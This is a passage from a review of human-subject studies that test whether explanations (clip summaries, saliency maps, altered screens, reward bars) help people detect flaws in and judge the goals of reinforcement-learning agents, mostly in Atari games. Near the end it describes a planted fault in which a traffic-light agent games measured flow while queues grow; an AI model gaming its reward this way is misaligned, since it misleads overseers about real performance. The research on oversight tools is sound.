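The list of four flaws helped Olson's participants in a similar way. They could check whether the screens supported each one. Without the list, they would have had to notice that the ship stayed still, realise that this was important, and work out that the agent couldn't see the ship. The driving study with hidden triggers also offered four options, but it asked participants to describe the change in behaviour in their own words too, which is a harder test of understanding.

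All 20 explained screens came from one episode, which kept the scenes similar and made an object that never moved easier to notice. Using one episode didn't make this flaw harder to find, because the ship was always hidden from the agent and almost any set of screens would have revealed it. A fault that appeared only late in the game or after a rare event could have been missing from all of them.

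Participants also saw a tally of their own answers. Even a normal agent's ship might stay still on one screen, so the flaw is evident only from a pattern over many screens. The tally reduced how much people had to remember, and an overseer could easily have a similar aid in practice.

Two other differences complicate the comparison. The researchers used different rules to choose the alternative actions for the two kinds of explanation, so the groups differed in more than whether the pictures were generated or real. They also trained the flawed agent's generator with a higher value of λ, which controls how strongly training removes information about the agent's choice from the encoder's code. They set λ to 100 for the flawed agent and 50 otherwise. A higher value tends to produce larger changes and can make the frames less realistic, so some of the nine people who found the right agent without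 diagnosing the flaw may have noticed a difference in the pictures that had nothing to do with the ship.

### Ranking deliberately damaged agents

People choosing an agent often have more than two candidates, and these may differ by degree. In *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2022) had 10 people rank six agents from best to worst. The agents played a larger version of noughts and crosses, in which a player needs four in a row on a 36-square board.

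The researchers trained one network, copied it, and added random numbers to the weights in one layer of each copy, so they did not have to design flaws by hand. They varied the layer and the amount of noise to make 24 "mutants", then chose five that differed widely in ability to use alongside the original. The technique needs few resources and works on almost any neural network, but the researchers acknowledge that random damage may not resemble the systematic errors that agents learn in training.

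A tournament of 1,000 games between each pair of agents gave the correct ranking. The original agent won 4,470 of its 5,000 games and the worst mutant won 503. Participants had two hours to watch any match-ups they chose. They could also consult three kinds of chart, which showed how highly an agent rated every square at each move.

Two of the 10 participants ranked all six agents correctly. On average, participants' placings were off by a total of 3.8 places, compared with 11.7 for a random order. Seven participants correctly placed the best agent, and seven the worst. Each of the two middle agents was placed correctly by only three participants.

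The third- and fourth-ranked agents were very close, with the third winning 526 of their 1,000 games against each other. Even the correct order depended on the measure, since the fifth-ranked agent beat a player making random moves 81% of the time, compared with 73% for the fourth.

Dodge and colleagues conclude that people can tell very good agents from very bad ones without much detail, but may need detailed explanations to separate agents of similar ability. They define an explanation's "resolution", by analogy with a microscope's, as the smallest difference it lets people detect. The idea is plausible, but every participant had the charts, so the study can't show how much the charts helped or whether more detailed ones would have helped more.

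The results suggest that watching more games may matter at least as much as studying each one closely. Four participants watched many games, spending about three minutes on each. Their rankings were off by a total of two places on average, and both perfect rankings came from this group. The five who studied fewer games more thoroughly were off by a total of 5.6 places on average. One of them saw the best agent play only once, in a game it happened to lose, and ranked it third. One of the two participants with perfect rankings watched 34 games. The weaker agent won about a quarter of them, but the others were enough to correct the impression those wins gave.

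This comparison is only suggestive because it involved just 10 people, who chose their own approach. Watching more games could help in this study because the damaged agents won less often. It would have helped far less in finding the Space Invaders agent with the hidden ship, which scored almost as well as the normal agent.

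## Telling Ms. Pacman agents apart from selected clips and altered screens

The people who ranked the damaged agents had two hours and chose which games to watch. An agent may play far more games than anyone could watch, so a person or a program has to choose which moments the overseer sees. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car that sits in traffic for an hour. People who watch long recordings may give up early or stop paying attention, and miss the few moments that matter.

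An early experiment with Ms. Pacman suggests that the choice of moments can greatly affect how useful an explanation appears. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, 40 people watched clips that stopped just before the agent made a turn, and predicted which way it would go. Half also saw three screenshots, and the other half saw three object saliency maps. The two groups did about equally well overall, at 56.5% correct with screenshots and 58.0% with maps, but the results varied greatly between the ten scenes. In one, 75% of the screenshot group expected the agent to go left for a cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly predicted that it would continue down towards some dots. In another, the screenshots worked better. A study that used only one of these two scenes could have found either the maps or the screenshots more helpful, depending on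 the scene.

### How HIGHLIGHTS chooses clips

Amir and Amir wrote HIGHLIGHTS, a program that produces policy summaries, short sets of clips chosen to show how an agent behaves. They compare these summaries to the videos that sports scouts use, although they wanted theirs to include failures as well as successes.

The program looks for situations in which the agent's choice matters most. It measures the importance of a situation s by the gap between the agent's highest and lowest Q-values:

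I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Suppose Ms. Pacman is in a corridor with dots on both sides, and the agent predicts a total future reward of 40 for going left and 38 for going right. The importance is the difference, 2, which is low because either move will do. Later, a ghost approaches from the right, and the predictions are 35 for left and 5 for right. The importance is now 30, so the second situation is a much better candidate for the summary.

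In the original experiments, the program ran 50 games and kept five clips. Whenever it found a situation more important than the least important one in the summary, it replaced the least important clip with one of the new situation. Each clip lasted 40 steps, including 10 after the important moment, so that viewers could see how the situation arose and what the agent did about it. The program left a gap between clips so that they would not overlap.

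A summary made this way can still be repetitive. Suppose it already contains a ghost chase with an importance of 48 and a dash for an energy pill with an importance of 30. If another ghost chase scores 45, the basic program may drop the dash to make room for it. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new situation with the most similar one already in the summary. It would compare the second chase with the first, leave the second out because its score is lower, and keep the dash.

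### When the agent's own estimates are wrong

The program uses the agent's own predictions to judge which moments matter. If an agent has not learned that ghosts are dangerous, it might predict 35 for going left and 34 for going right when a ghost is approaching from the right. The importance is then only 1, less than in the quiet corridor, so the summary would probably leave out the moment an overseer most needs to see. An agent that has learned the danger but handles it badly is easier to catch, because the gap between its predictions will still be large.

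Amir and Amir acknowledge that poor agents may not recognise situations people would consider important. They suggest combining the importance scores of several agents, which should help unless all the agents miss the same situations. The program also can't show a situation that never came up in the recorded games.

This reliance on the agent's estimates is less of a problem for someone who wants to know the agent's goal. If an agent's only goal is to get energy pills, its summary will tend to show moments when it could gain or lose one. Those moments are good evidence of its goal, but they may not be the ones when it is most likely to do harm.

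Estimates can also be wrong for actions that the agent never takes. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, found this when they applied the method to deep Q-networks playing the Atari version of the game. Amir and Amir had used a simpler version with at most four moves and an agent that calculated its Q-values from seven features of the game. The Atari agents had nine moves, some of which did the same thing, and two of the three agents largely neglected certain moves. An agent learns little about a move it rarely tries, so the lowest Q-value could be too low.

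Huber and colleagues therefore measured the gap between the best and second-best actions. This avoids the neglected moves, but if "left" and "up-left" have the same effect and the agent values them equally, the gap is zero even when every other move leads into a ghost.

### Choosing the better player

Amir and Amir tested the summaries by asking people which of two Ms. Pacman agents they would like to play on their behalf, with a small bonus for picking the higher scorer. Each pair came from a set of three agents that differed only in how long they had trained. The three averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, and the clips did not show the score.

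In the first experiment, 40 people compared every pair of agents using three kinds of summary: selected clips, random clips, and the first clips from the agent's play. The odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with selected clips as with random ones. At that ratio, someone who is right 60% of the time with random clips would be right about 78% of the time with selected ones.

Participants' odds of identifying the better agent were 12 times as high with selected clips as with the first clips. The first clips were especially misleading when participants compared the best agent with the worst, which should have been the easiest comparison. Amir and Amir suggest this was because the best agent took more risks early in the game, and several participants described its play as risky. An overseer who watches an agent from the start until time runs out could easily make the same mistake.

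The second experiment, with 48 people, added HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which picks more varied clips. The odds of a correct choice were 3.1 times as high with the basic program as with random clips, and 5.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. The variety helped most with the hardest pair to tell apart, the two weakest agents. Many participants explained their choice by pointing to a clip in which a ghost caught the weaker agent.

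People were not reliably more confident when they were more accurate. In the second experiment, they did much better with the basic program's clips than with random ones but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers tend to think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it leaves out. They also warn that people may give too much weight to a single event, and recommend telling viewers how common each situation is.

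Choosing between agents with different amounts of training is like checking whether an update has improved an agent. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that researchers have focused much more on how agents learn from people's feedback than on how people can tell whether the feedback helped.

### Selected clips with and without saliency maps

Huber and colleagues tested whether selected clips could also help people understand an agent's strategy, and whether adding saliency maps would help further. They trained three Ms. Pacman agents for 5 million steps each. The regular agent learned from the game's score, the second received rewards only for eating energy pills, and the third learned from the score with an extra penalty of 100 whenever a ghost caught it.

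The researchers recruited 133 people online and divided them into four groups of 33 or 34. Two groups saw random clips and two saw clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. One group of each kind also saw saliency maps, laid over the videos in green. Each summary had five clips, each showing one chosen moment with 10 steps on either side. The five clips totaled 105 steps, about 1% of the play the researchers had recorded for each agent.

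Participants first described each agent's strategy and chose up to three objects they thought mattered most to it, such as ghosts or energy pills. They gained points for objects that two of the researchers had listed as relevant before the study, and lost points for others. They then saw the agents in pairs and chose which one should play for them. The right answer was the agent with the higher average score.

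| What participants saw | Average score for picking objects | Correct choices of the better player |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random clips with saliency maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| Selected clips | 2.50 | 70% |
| Selected clips with saliency maps | 2.55 | 71% |

People who saw random clips without maps chose the better player 54% of the time, only slightly more often than chance. Selected clips raised this to 70% (p = 0.014). They also helped people pick the right objects, both without maps (p = 0.008) and with them (p = 0.00003).

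Huber and colleagues measured effect sizes on a scale where 0 means no difference between two groups and 1 means everyone in one group outscored everyone in the other. Selecting the clips had an effect of 0.34 on picking objects without maps and 0.58 with them. Its effect on choosing the better player was 0.30 without maps and 0.13 with them, though the 0.13 was not statistically significant.

The saliency maps had mixed effects, none of them statistically significant. They may have helped people who saw random clips choose the better player (p = 0.062). They may also have helped people who saw selected clips describe strategy in writing, with scores rising from 1.50 points to 2.13 (p = 0.088). Participants with maps were more likely to notice that the agents relied mainly on the area around Ms. Pacman herself.

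With random clips, however, the maps seem to have made people worse at picking the important objects. The score fell from 1.50 to 0.73. The researchers had predicted an improvement and apparently tested only for that, which gave p = 0.965. Testing for a change in either direction would give p of about 0.07, which is some evidence of harm.

Many participants seem to have made little use of the maps. In the strategy task, fewer than one in three of their explanations mentioned the green highlighting, and in the comparison task even fewer did. The maps moved with the video and were hard to follow. Some people in the pilot studies also misread them. They thought highlights spread across the screen meant the agent was considering more information, when it had not yet learned what was important. The maps also looked similar whichever action was being explained, so even an attentive viewer would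 have struggled to learn from them why the agent had made a particular move.

The 17 people with advanced experience of AI did better at choosing agents when they had heat maps, but each group included only four or five of them, so this is weak evidence. Selecting the right moments seems to matter more than adding heat maps, at least for people without technical training.

### Altered screens and three different aims

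Olson and colleagues' altered screens had helped people spot an object that an agent ignored. *GANterfactual-RL* tested whether such screens can also help people work out an agent's goal. It used a new generator, trained more directly to draw screens that would change the agent's action.

The study used three Ms. Pacman agents. One was trained on the normal game score, in which blue ghosts are worth the most. Another was rewarded only for eating energy pills, and the third got a small reward for every step it survived. Participants saw five still screens per agent, selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with the agent's action written above each. One group saw only these screens. The other two groups could also move a slider to turn each screen into an altered version, generated by Olson's method for one group and the new method for the other.

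For each agent, participants chose up to two objects as most important to its strategy. They earned a point if they chose the object the agent had learned to focus on, with or without Ms. Pacman, and nothing else. Picking one of the other five objects at random for each agent would earn an average of 0.6 points out of 3.

| What participants saw | People | Average points out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original screens only | 30 | 0.80 |
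| With altered screens from Olson's method | 28 | 1.18 |
| With altered screens from the new method | 23 | 1.65 |

The new method did significantly better than the original screens alone (p = 0.001) and Olson's method (p = 0.038). The effect sizes were 0.48 and 0.28 on the scale Huber and colleagues used. Olson's screens seem to have helped people a little, although the developers had expected them to mislead. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.09.

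The new screens also reflected the agents' behavior more accurately. When given the altered screens, the three agents took the intended action 46% to 59% of the time with the new method and 20% to 28% with Olson's. Choosing at random among the five actions would give 20%. Roughly half of the new method's explanations were still wrong about what the agent would do.

The averages may make the benefit look somewhat larger than it is. Each group began with 30 people, but the researchers excluded seven from the group with the new screens, two from the group with Olson's and none from the group with only original screens. One reason for exclusion was never looking at the altered screens, which could not apply to the group that had none. The participants who remained in the other two groups may therefore have been more careful on average.

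A better understanding of the agents did not help people choose between them. Participants saw the agents in pairs, along with their own earlier descriptions, and predicted which would score more points and which would survive longer. The three groups did about equally well. The cautious agent survived longest but scored least, although people often assume that an agent that survives longer will also score more. Predicting how well an agent will do requires knowing both its goal and how the game rewards different strategies.

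Participants did not like the altered screens, and some complained about visual errors in them. People who saw only the original screens rated their satisfaction at 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.20 for those who saw Olson's versions. The new method did not improve satisfaction over the original screens either. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) found a milder mismatch between what people preferred and what helped them. Its new kind of summary for teams of agents helped people answer questions about how the agents coordinated, but they showed only a limited preference for it. Asking overseers which explanation they prefer is therefore a poor substitute for testing what they learn from each one.

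### Breaking down the expected reward, in Pacman and on a highway

An ordinary Q-value combines everything an agent expects to gain or lose. Reward decomposition keeps the parts separate. The agent learns one Q-value for each type of reward, and chooses the action with the highest total:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

Suppose a Ms. Pacman agent expects that going left will bring 6 points from dots, 3 from energy pills, 2 from blue ghosts and −1 from dying, for a total of 10. For going right, it expects 2, 1, 9 and −3, for a total of 9. It goes left, and a bar chart of these values shows that the dots are its main reason. The same kind of chart had helped people describe an agent's decisions in the study by Anderson and colleagues.

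The bars come from the numbers the agent uses to choose its action, so they are more trustworthy than a heat map made afterwards. However, developers have to build the separate parts into the agent before training, and they must be able to divide its reward into types that people understand.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) tested reward-decomposition bars and selected clips in both Ms. Pacman and a highway-driving simulator. This makes the study useful for checking whether a finding from a game holds in another task.

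The three Ms. Pacman agents preferred dots, energy pills and blue ghosts, respectively. The four highway agents received different rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and driving in the right-hand lane. The "Fast and Furious" agent, for example, earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping right. Participants compared two types of reward at a time and said which one the agent preferred, or whether it was indifferent. After exclusions, 159 participants remained for Ms. Pacman and 127 for the highway.

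In each task, the researchers divided participants into four groups. Two groups watched short videos, either random or selected by a version of HIGHLIGHTS. The other two saw still images of random or selected moments, each with a bar chart.

| Comparison | Ms. Pacman | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Selected videos against random videos | Selected better (p = 0.002) | No significant difference |
| Random stills with bars against random videos | Bars better (p < 0.001) | Bars better (p = 0.014) |
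| Random stills with bars against selected videos | Bars better (p < 0.001) | Bars better (p = 0.017) |
| Selected stills with bars against random stills with bars | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Unlike the bars, selected clips lost their advantage on the highway. Septon and colleagues suggest that the highway allows too few kinds of behaviour for the choice of clip to matter much. This seems plausible because a car that keeps to the right-hand lane may show it in almost any clip, whereas a Ms. Pacman maze has only four energy pills, so a random clip will often contain no sign of whether the agent goes after them. If this is the reason, selecting clips should help most when revealing moments are rare.

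The two experiments also differed in other ways. The highway summaries had eight scenes per agent instead of five, which gave random selection a better chance of including something useful. The researchers measured importance by the gap between the best and worst actions in the highway study, and between the best and second-best in the Ms. Pacman study. The highway study also had fewer participants, so it was less likely to detect a small benefit. Its results are a good reason not to assume that selected clips will help in a new task, but they can't show which of the differences between the experiments was responsible for the different results.

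The success of the bars in Ms. Pacman also calls for caution because, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge, the bars may have suited the task too well. The maze contains so many dots that an agent can prioritize them even if each is worth little, so the researchers could not determine its preferences from its rewards alone. Instead, they watched each agent's actions and Q-values over several games. The bars displayed those same Q-values, which gave participants who saw them an advantage. In the highway task, the right answers seem to follow from the rewards, so the result there is probably the fairer test of the bars.

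Selected moments and bars together may have helped people when an agent preferred one thing only slightly to another. When asked whether "Fast and Furious" preferred speeding up or changing lanes, 55% of people who had both were right, compared with 44% for random moments with bars, 26% for selected moments without bars and 18% for random moments without bars. For the Ms. Pacman agent that slightly preferred blue ghosts to dots, even the best group was right 31% of the time, no better than guessing among the three possible answers. These were individual comparisons within a larger study, and across all the agents the combination had no significant advantage over bars alone.

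A later study, *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (Septon, Amitai and Amir, 2023), combined the bars with a different kind of clip, which contrasted the agent's action with an alternative. People did significantly better with both than with either alone. A clip of the alternative may add more to the bars than another example of the agent's normal behavior.

### Agents that are harder to summarise

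HIGHLIGHTS needs a separate Q-value for each action in a fixed set. An Atari joystick has such a set, but a robot arm or a steering wheel can move by any amount. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) identifies this as a limit of the earlier summary methods and proposes choosing clips by how far two agents' behaviour diverges, which also suits an overseer who has to choose between the agents.

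Clips are also of little use when an agent's task is not visual. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes summaries as useful for visual tasks but unsuitable for agents such as personal assistants. Written summaries are a possible alternative. In a test described in *From Actions to Words* (2025), people read a language model's summary of an agent's behaviour or watched HIGHLIGHTS clips, then tried to identify the agent from videos. The agents moved through a small grid world, and one of them acted at random. A written summary can cover far more play than five short clips, but the overseer has to trust the language model's description of behaviour that a clip would show directly.

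## Identifying a Ms. Pacman agent's goal, and how confident people are when wrong

In the studies of clips and altered screens, people compared Ms. Pacman agents or picked out the objects that mattered to the agents. Towers and colleagues asked people to name an agent's goal and say how confident they were in each answer. Confidence matters because an overseer who is wrong about the goal may look for more evidence if unsure, but will probably approve the agent if confident.

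### Four goals and four kinds of explanation

The researchers trained four deep Q-networks for 10 million steps each, using a different reward for each. The first agent earned 1 point for every dot it ate. The second earned 1 point for every energy pill or blue ghost it ate. The third earned half a point for every step it stayed alive. The fourth lost half a point for every step, so its best strategy was to die quickly. The researchers included this goal to test whether people can recognise irrational behaviour.

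All 100 participants saw four kinds of explanation, in random order, and answered four questions about each. Each question showed a game screen and an explanation of one agent's decision there, and participants chose which of the four goals the agent had. One kind was a video of the same agent playing on from a similar moment in its training. Another described, in words and a chart, the agent's predicted rewards at each of the next 40 steps. The third was a sentence stating the agent's next move. The last was a saliency map made with SARFA, which highlights what matters specifically to the chosen move.

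An ordinary Q-value doesn't show the reward an agent expects at each step, because it adds them all together. With a discount factor of 0.99, the Q-value is 1.98 whether the agent expects 1 point at the first step and 1 at the third, or 2 points at the second. In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) changed the network to predict the reward for each future step separately. A language model then summarises the predictions for people without technical training.

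| Explanation | Correct answers | People with at least three of four right |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment | 53.0% | 44 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 9 |
| Next move | 28.7% | 8 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 5 |

Someone who guessed every time would be right 25% of the time on average, and about 5 in 100 such people would get at least three of the four questions right. Only the videos led to clearly better results than guessing for every goal.

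Towers developed both the video and expected-reward methods, and describes them in detail in a doctoral thesis, *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (2025). The task also suits these methods, because both show what an agent expects or tends to do later, while the other two explain only the next move. A saliency map that fails to reveal a long-term goal may still help with a narrower question, such as whether an agent is reading hint pixels.

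### Why people recognised some goals and not others

When shown the expected rewards, participants identified the agent that was trying to die 50.5% of the time, but they were right about the other three goals only about 30% of the time. Only the agent that was trying to die had negative rewards, so participants could identify it by the minus sign alone. To tell the others apart, they had to connect a pattern of rewards with a goal. For example, the survival agent's expected rewards should be a steady half point at every step, while the dot-eating agent's should be larger and come at less regular intervals.

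The minus sign came from how the researchers had written the reward. They could probably have produced much the same behaviour by giving the agent 1 point for each life it lost, which would have removed the clue. About half of the answers were wrong even with the clue, and an overseer of a real system could not count on having one.

From the videos, people identified the agent's goal most often when it was eating energy pills and ghosts (69.3%) and least often when it was eating dots (40.5%). Slightly more answers gave the dot-eating agent's goal as pills and ghosts than gave the correct one. An agent clearing the maze of dots also eats energy pills, and eating a pill is probably more noticeable in a clip than eating another dot.

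Many people who watched the videos also misidentified the goal of the agent that was trying to die. Of 100 answers, 45 were right, 28 said its goal was to eat pills and ghosts, and 21 said it was to survive. An agent that runs at a ghost may look as if it is hunting. The researchers acknowledge that their agents sometimes played poorly, so a viewer could reasonably take a deliberate death for a mistake.

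An agent's next move alone reveals very little about its goal, and participants who had only that information seem to have guessed goals a player would normally have. They answered "survive" 144 times and "eat dots" 111 times, although each was the right answer only 100 times. Towers and colleagues suggest that people preferred to believe an agent was trying to survive or eat dots rather than trying to die. This preference probably inflated the 46.5% accuracy for the survival agent, since participants also answered "survive" on about a third of the questions where it was wrong. But participants were only mildly reluctant to think an agent wanted to die. They chose that goal 86 times, more often than pills and ghosts, a sensible goal they chose only 59 times.

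With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals, and the researchers conclude that people consistently misread the maps. That conclusion may be too strong, because guessing would produce the same result about one time in three. The best evidence of misreading comes from the agent that was trying to die, where 37 of 100 answers gave eating dots as its goal. As in Amidar, a map could show that an object mattered to the agent but not why. If a ghost was bright, the agent might be avoiding it, hunting it or trying to run into it.

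People who spent longer on the survey were only somewhat more accurate (a correlation of 0.325). Careless participants may partly explain this correlation, because the survey had no attention checks after the comprehension questions.

### Accuracy at each level of confidence

Participants rated their confidence in every answer on a five-point scale. The table combines the two lowest levels and the two highest, because few people used the ends of the scale. It shows the percentage of correct answers, with the total number of answers in brackets.

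| Explanation | Unconfident | Neutral | Confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment | 38% (37) | 49% (92) | 57% (271) |
| Expected rewards | 35% (88) | 33% (132) | 37% (180) |
| Next move | 33% (51) | 29% (129) | 28% (220) |
| Saliency map | 18% (97) | 25% (115) | 24% (188) |

Participants were confident or very confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers, and 533 of those answers (62%) were wrong. These confident answers were right 57% of the time with the videos and 24% of the time with saliency maps, which is what guessing would achieve. The scale did not define how often a "confident" person should expect to be right, so whether 57% shows overconfidence is debatable, but 24% is too low for any reasonable meaning of "confident".

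With the videos, accuracy rose with confidence, so an overseer could give some weight to how sure they felt. With the other explanations, confidence was almost useless as a guide to accuracy. Towers and colleagues report that people who saw the next move were less accurate when they were more confident, but this trend depends on the two ends of the scale. Accuracy was between 28.6% and 29.7% at all three middle levels, higher among the 9 "very unconfident" answers, and lower among the 48 "very confident" ones.

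Participants also rated how well each kind of explanation had helped them understand the agent's goal. They gave the next-move sentence 3.50 out of 5, close to the videos' 3.56, although their accuracy with it was barely better than chance. They rated the expected rewards lowest, at 3.01, despite being more accurate with them than with the next move or the saliency maps. A developer who relied on the ratings would have chosen the next-move sentence over the expected rewards. The thesis describes participants in both of its surveys as preferring its future-focused explanations, but in this survey that was true only of the videos.

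### What a group without explanations would have added

Every participant saw all four kinds of explanation, so there was no comparison group without one. This matters less for overall accuracy than it might seem, because the survey paired each of the 20 screens equally often with each of the four agents. The screen alone gave no clue to the goal, so people who saw only the screens would have averaged 25%, however they guessed.

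Accuracy on a single goal is harder to interpret, because people who tend to answer "survive" will often be right about the survival agent. Testing a group without explanations would have shown how strong that tendency is.

The lack of a group that saw only the screen, without explanations, matters most for the findings on confidence. Towers and colleagues conclude that the explanations caused people to overestimate their ability to identify goals. This may be true, but their study can't show it, because people might have been just as confident without the explanations.

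*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measured people's confidence before and after an explanation in a different task. People answered each question before seeing an AI system's prediction, after seeing it, and again after seeing an explanation. Their average confidence was 3.66 at first, 3.61 after the prediction and 3.81 after the explanation. The increase after the explanation was statistically significant (p = 0.010), but the explanation did not make people more accurate. This supports the suspicion that explanations can create false confidence, although answering the same question a third time may also make people surer.

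The most successful explanation was a clip of the agent playing at a similar moment in training. A comparison with a clip of the agent playing on from the screen in question would also have been useful, because the study can't show whether the training clip is any better.

Gyevnar and Towers had recommended including a condition with no explanation, and suggested that a description of the agent's next action could sometimes serve as that condition. By that standard, the baseline is the 28.7% accuracy with the next-move sentence. Participants were less accurate with the saliency maps. With the expected rewards, they gave 25 more correct answers out of 400 than at baseline, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

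### Testing what people can do with an explanation

Gyevnar and Towers argue that researchers should judge an explanation by its "actionability", meaning its ability to affect what people do. Ratings of confidence or understanding are opinions, which can depend on how a question is worded or who answers it. Researchers often call an explanation successful because people rated it highly, without testing whether it served its purpose.

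Gyevnar and Towers describe several tests besides predicting an agent's next action or overall goal. People could name the agent's sub-goal for the next few moves, such as crossing a bridge. This suits long tasks, but researchers have no agreed way to establish the right answer. People could also say what would have to change in a situation for the agent to act differently. If a person and an agent work together, researchers can measure how well the team does or how often the two get in each other's way.

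Such tests restrict what an explanation can contain. If researchers ask people to name the agent's goal, the explanation can't state it, even though that might be the most useful explanation in practice. Gyevnar and Towers still see a use for ratings, which can help predict whether people will adopt an explanation. Comparing ratings with accuracy can also reveal false confidence, as it did in the Ms. Pacman survey.

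*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for this position from outside games. Its 200 participants predicted how a simulated AI system would classify line charts of data over time. A highlight marked the part of each chart that supposedly determined the system's decision. For one group the highlight was fully correct, while for the others it overlapped the true region by 85%, 70% or 55%.

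People with fully correct highlights predicted 69% of the decisions. People whose highlights had 55% overlap predicted 52.5%, when guessing would give 50%. But 37% of this second group still agreed that they understood how the system worked, compared with 59% of the first. People's ratings correlated with their accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct, and then only modestly (0.28 to 0.43). An overseer usually can't tell whether an explanation is correct, so they can't tell when their feeling of understanding is reliable.

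The experiment also suggests that a single objective test may not be enough. Of the 23 people who predicted at least 80% of the decisions with fully correct highlights, only 12 could name the pattern the system used.

Many researchers do not test their explanations on people. Saulières counted user studies in only 55 of 238 papers on explaining reinforcement learning. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found that, of 237 explainable AI papers claiming their methods were explainable to people, 56% had tested that claim with people. In many of those tests, participants did little more than say whether they found the method explainable, or they compared it with an obviously worse one.

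### Trust ratings in recent studies

Researchers still use trust ratings, though often alongside an objective test. In *ReShap* (November 2026), Qian, Guo and Zhao trained a decision tree to imitate a Ms. Pacman agent. The tree chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no tests on 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen. One test is whether the thirteenth number is at most 0.81.

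Fifty people received the tree and worked out which action it would choose in four situations. The researchers recorded participants' accuracy and response times, then asked them to rate their trust in the tree from 1 ("I would not rely on this model's decisions at all") to 5. The paper presents the results only in charts, without averages or statistical tests, and concludes that the method preserves "human comprehension and trust".

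The accuracy test is a weak measure of comprehension because someone can follow the tree by comparing numbers with thresholds, without knowing what the agent is doing in the maze. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the 16 numbers have no clear meaning. The published questions also don't match the published tree. They give values for the second, fourth and twelfth numbers, but the tree begins by testing the thirteenth, so participants presumably saw a different version.

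A more basic problem with the trust rating is that trust is desirable only if the agent deserves it. The study included no faulty tree, so a high rating could mean either that people had judged the tree well or that they would have trusted anything presented this way.

Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, also asked about trust. They drew diagrams of how the numbers of different units affect one another in a simple strategy game. Eight experienced players of such games rated the diagrams above 4 out of 5 on average on every trust question. When predicting what would happen a few steps later, the players got 8 out of 8 predictions right with the diagrams. They got 4 out of 8 right when, instead of the diagrams, they could look back at earlier moments and see how much each feature mattered.

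The predictions are better evidence than the ratings, but there were very few, and Zhang and colleagues describe their results as exploratory. One player said the diagrams made them "feel more confident in predicting the agent's next moves". But for three of the four explanations in the Ms. Pacman survey, people's confidence did not indicate how accurate they were.

### Scoring explanations by whether they help repair an agent

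Developers often want an explanation because an agent isn't working and they need to fix it. In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) propose a benchmark called EvalXRL that would directly measure how much explanations help with this. They published the design in August 2026 and planned to run a pilot next, but no results appear to have followed by early December.

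A language model working as a coder would receive a deliberately broken agent and one explanation method. It could read and edit the code, run experiments, retrain the agent, and use the explanation method repeatedly to test its ideas about the fault. It would not have to say what was wrong. The score would depend only on how well the agent performed after the repair:

score = (repaired − broken) / (intact − broken)

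Each term is the agent's performance in that condition, and the benchmark limits the score to between 0 and 1. If the intact agent earns 100 points, the broken one 40 and the repaired one 85, the score is (85 − 40) / (100 − 40), or 0.75. Rachum and colleagues would repeat each combination of fault and method at least six times, because reinforcement learning results vary widely between runs.

The design includes a comparison that the Ms. Pacman survey lacked, a control condition in which the coder gets no explanation method and has to work from the code, the agent and its environment. If the coder scores 0.60 this way, a method that raises the score to 0.75 adds only 0.15. This control may be hard to beat. In ALMANACS, a 2023 benchmark for explanations of language models that Rachum and colleagues cite, no explanation method did better than having no explanation.

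In a second control condition, the coder gets a plain description of the fault, which gives a rough upper limit on how much an explanation could help. If the coder still can't fully restore the agent, the remaining difficulty is probably in making the repair rather than finding the fault.

None of the main planned tasks is an Atari game. The simplest is a 36-square grid where an agent collects treasures worth 10 points or 1 point and avoids pits. In one version, the researchers would lower the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.3. With the normal value, a large treasure five steps away is worth 9.6 points to the agent and a small one two steps away is worth 0.99, so it goes for the large one. With the faulty value, the large treasure is worth 0.08 and the small one 0.3, so it goes for the small one.

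The other two tasks simulate work that agents might do outside games. One agent cools a data centre, and its faults include a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high and a move from summer weather to winter. The other controls traffic lights. It might have trained on quiet roads and then face rush hour, or it might switch the signals back and forth in a way that increases measured traffic flow while the queues grow. Rachum and colleagues chose these tasks because a technician or transport engineer could face similar repairs. They acknowledge that their planted faults leave out many real ones, such as errors in the data supplied to an agent.

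They predict that at least one explanation method will make repairs worse for at least one fault, by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause. The usual score can't fall below 0, so they would use a version without that limit to detect such harm. The prediction is plausible because in audits of language models, tools that perform well on their own often fail to help an investigator.

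A strong coder may find some faults by reading the code, such as a discount factor of 0.3. If that happened often, the control without explanations would score almost as well as every method, and we would learn little about the explanations from the benchmark. Faults caused by a change in the weather or the traffic should be a better test, because the code contains no mistake to find. The coder also knows from the start that the agent is broken, so the design can't measure whether an explanation would alert an overseer to an unsuspected fault or raise a false alarm about a sound agent.

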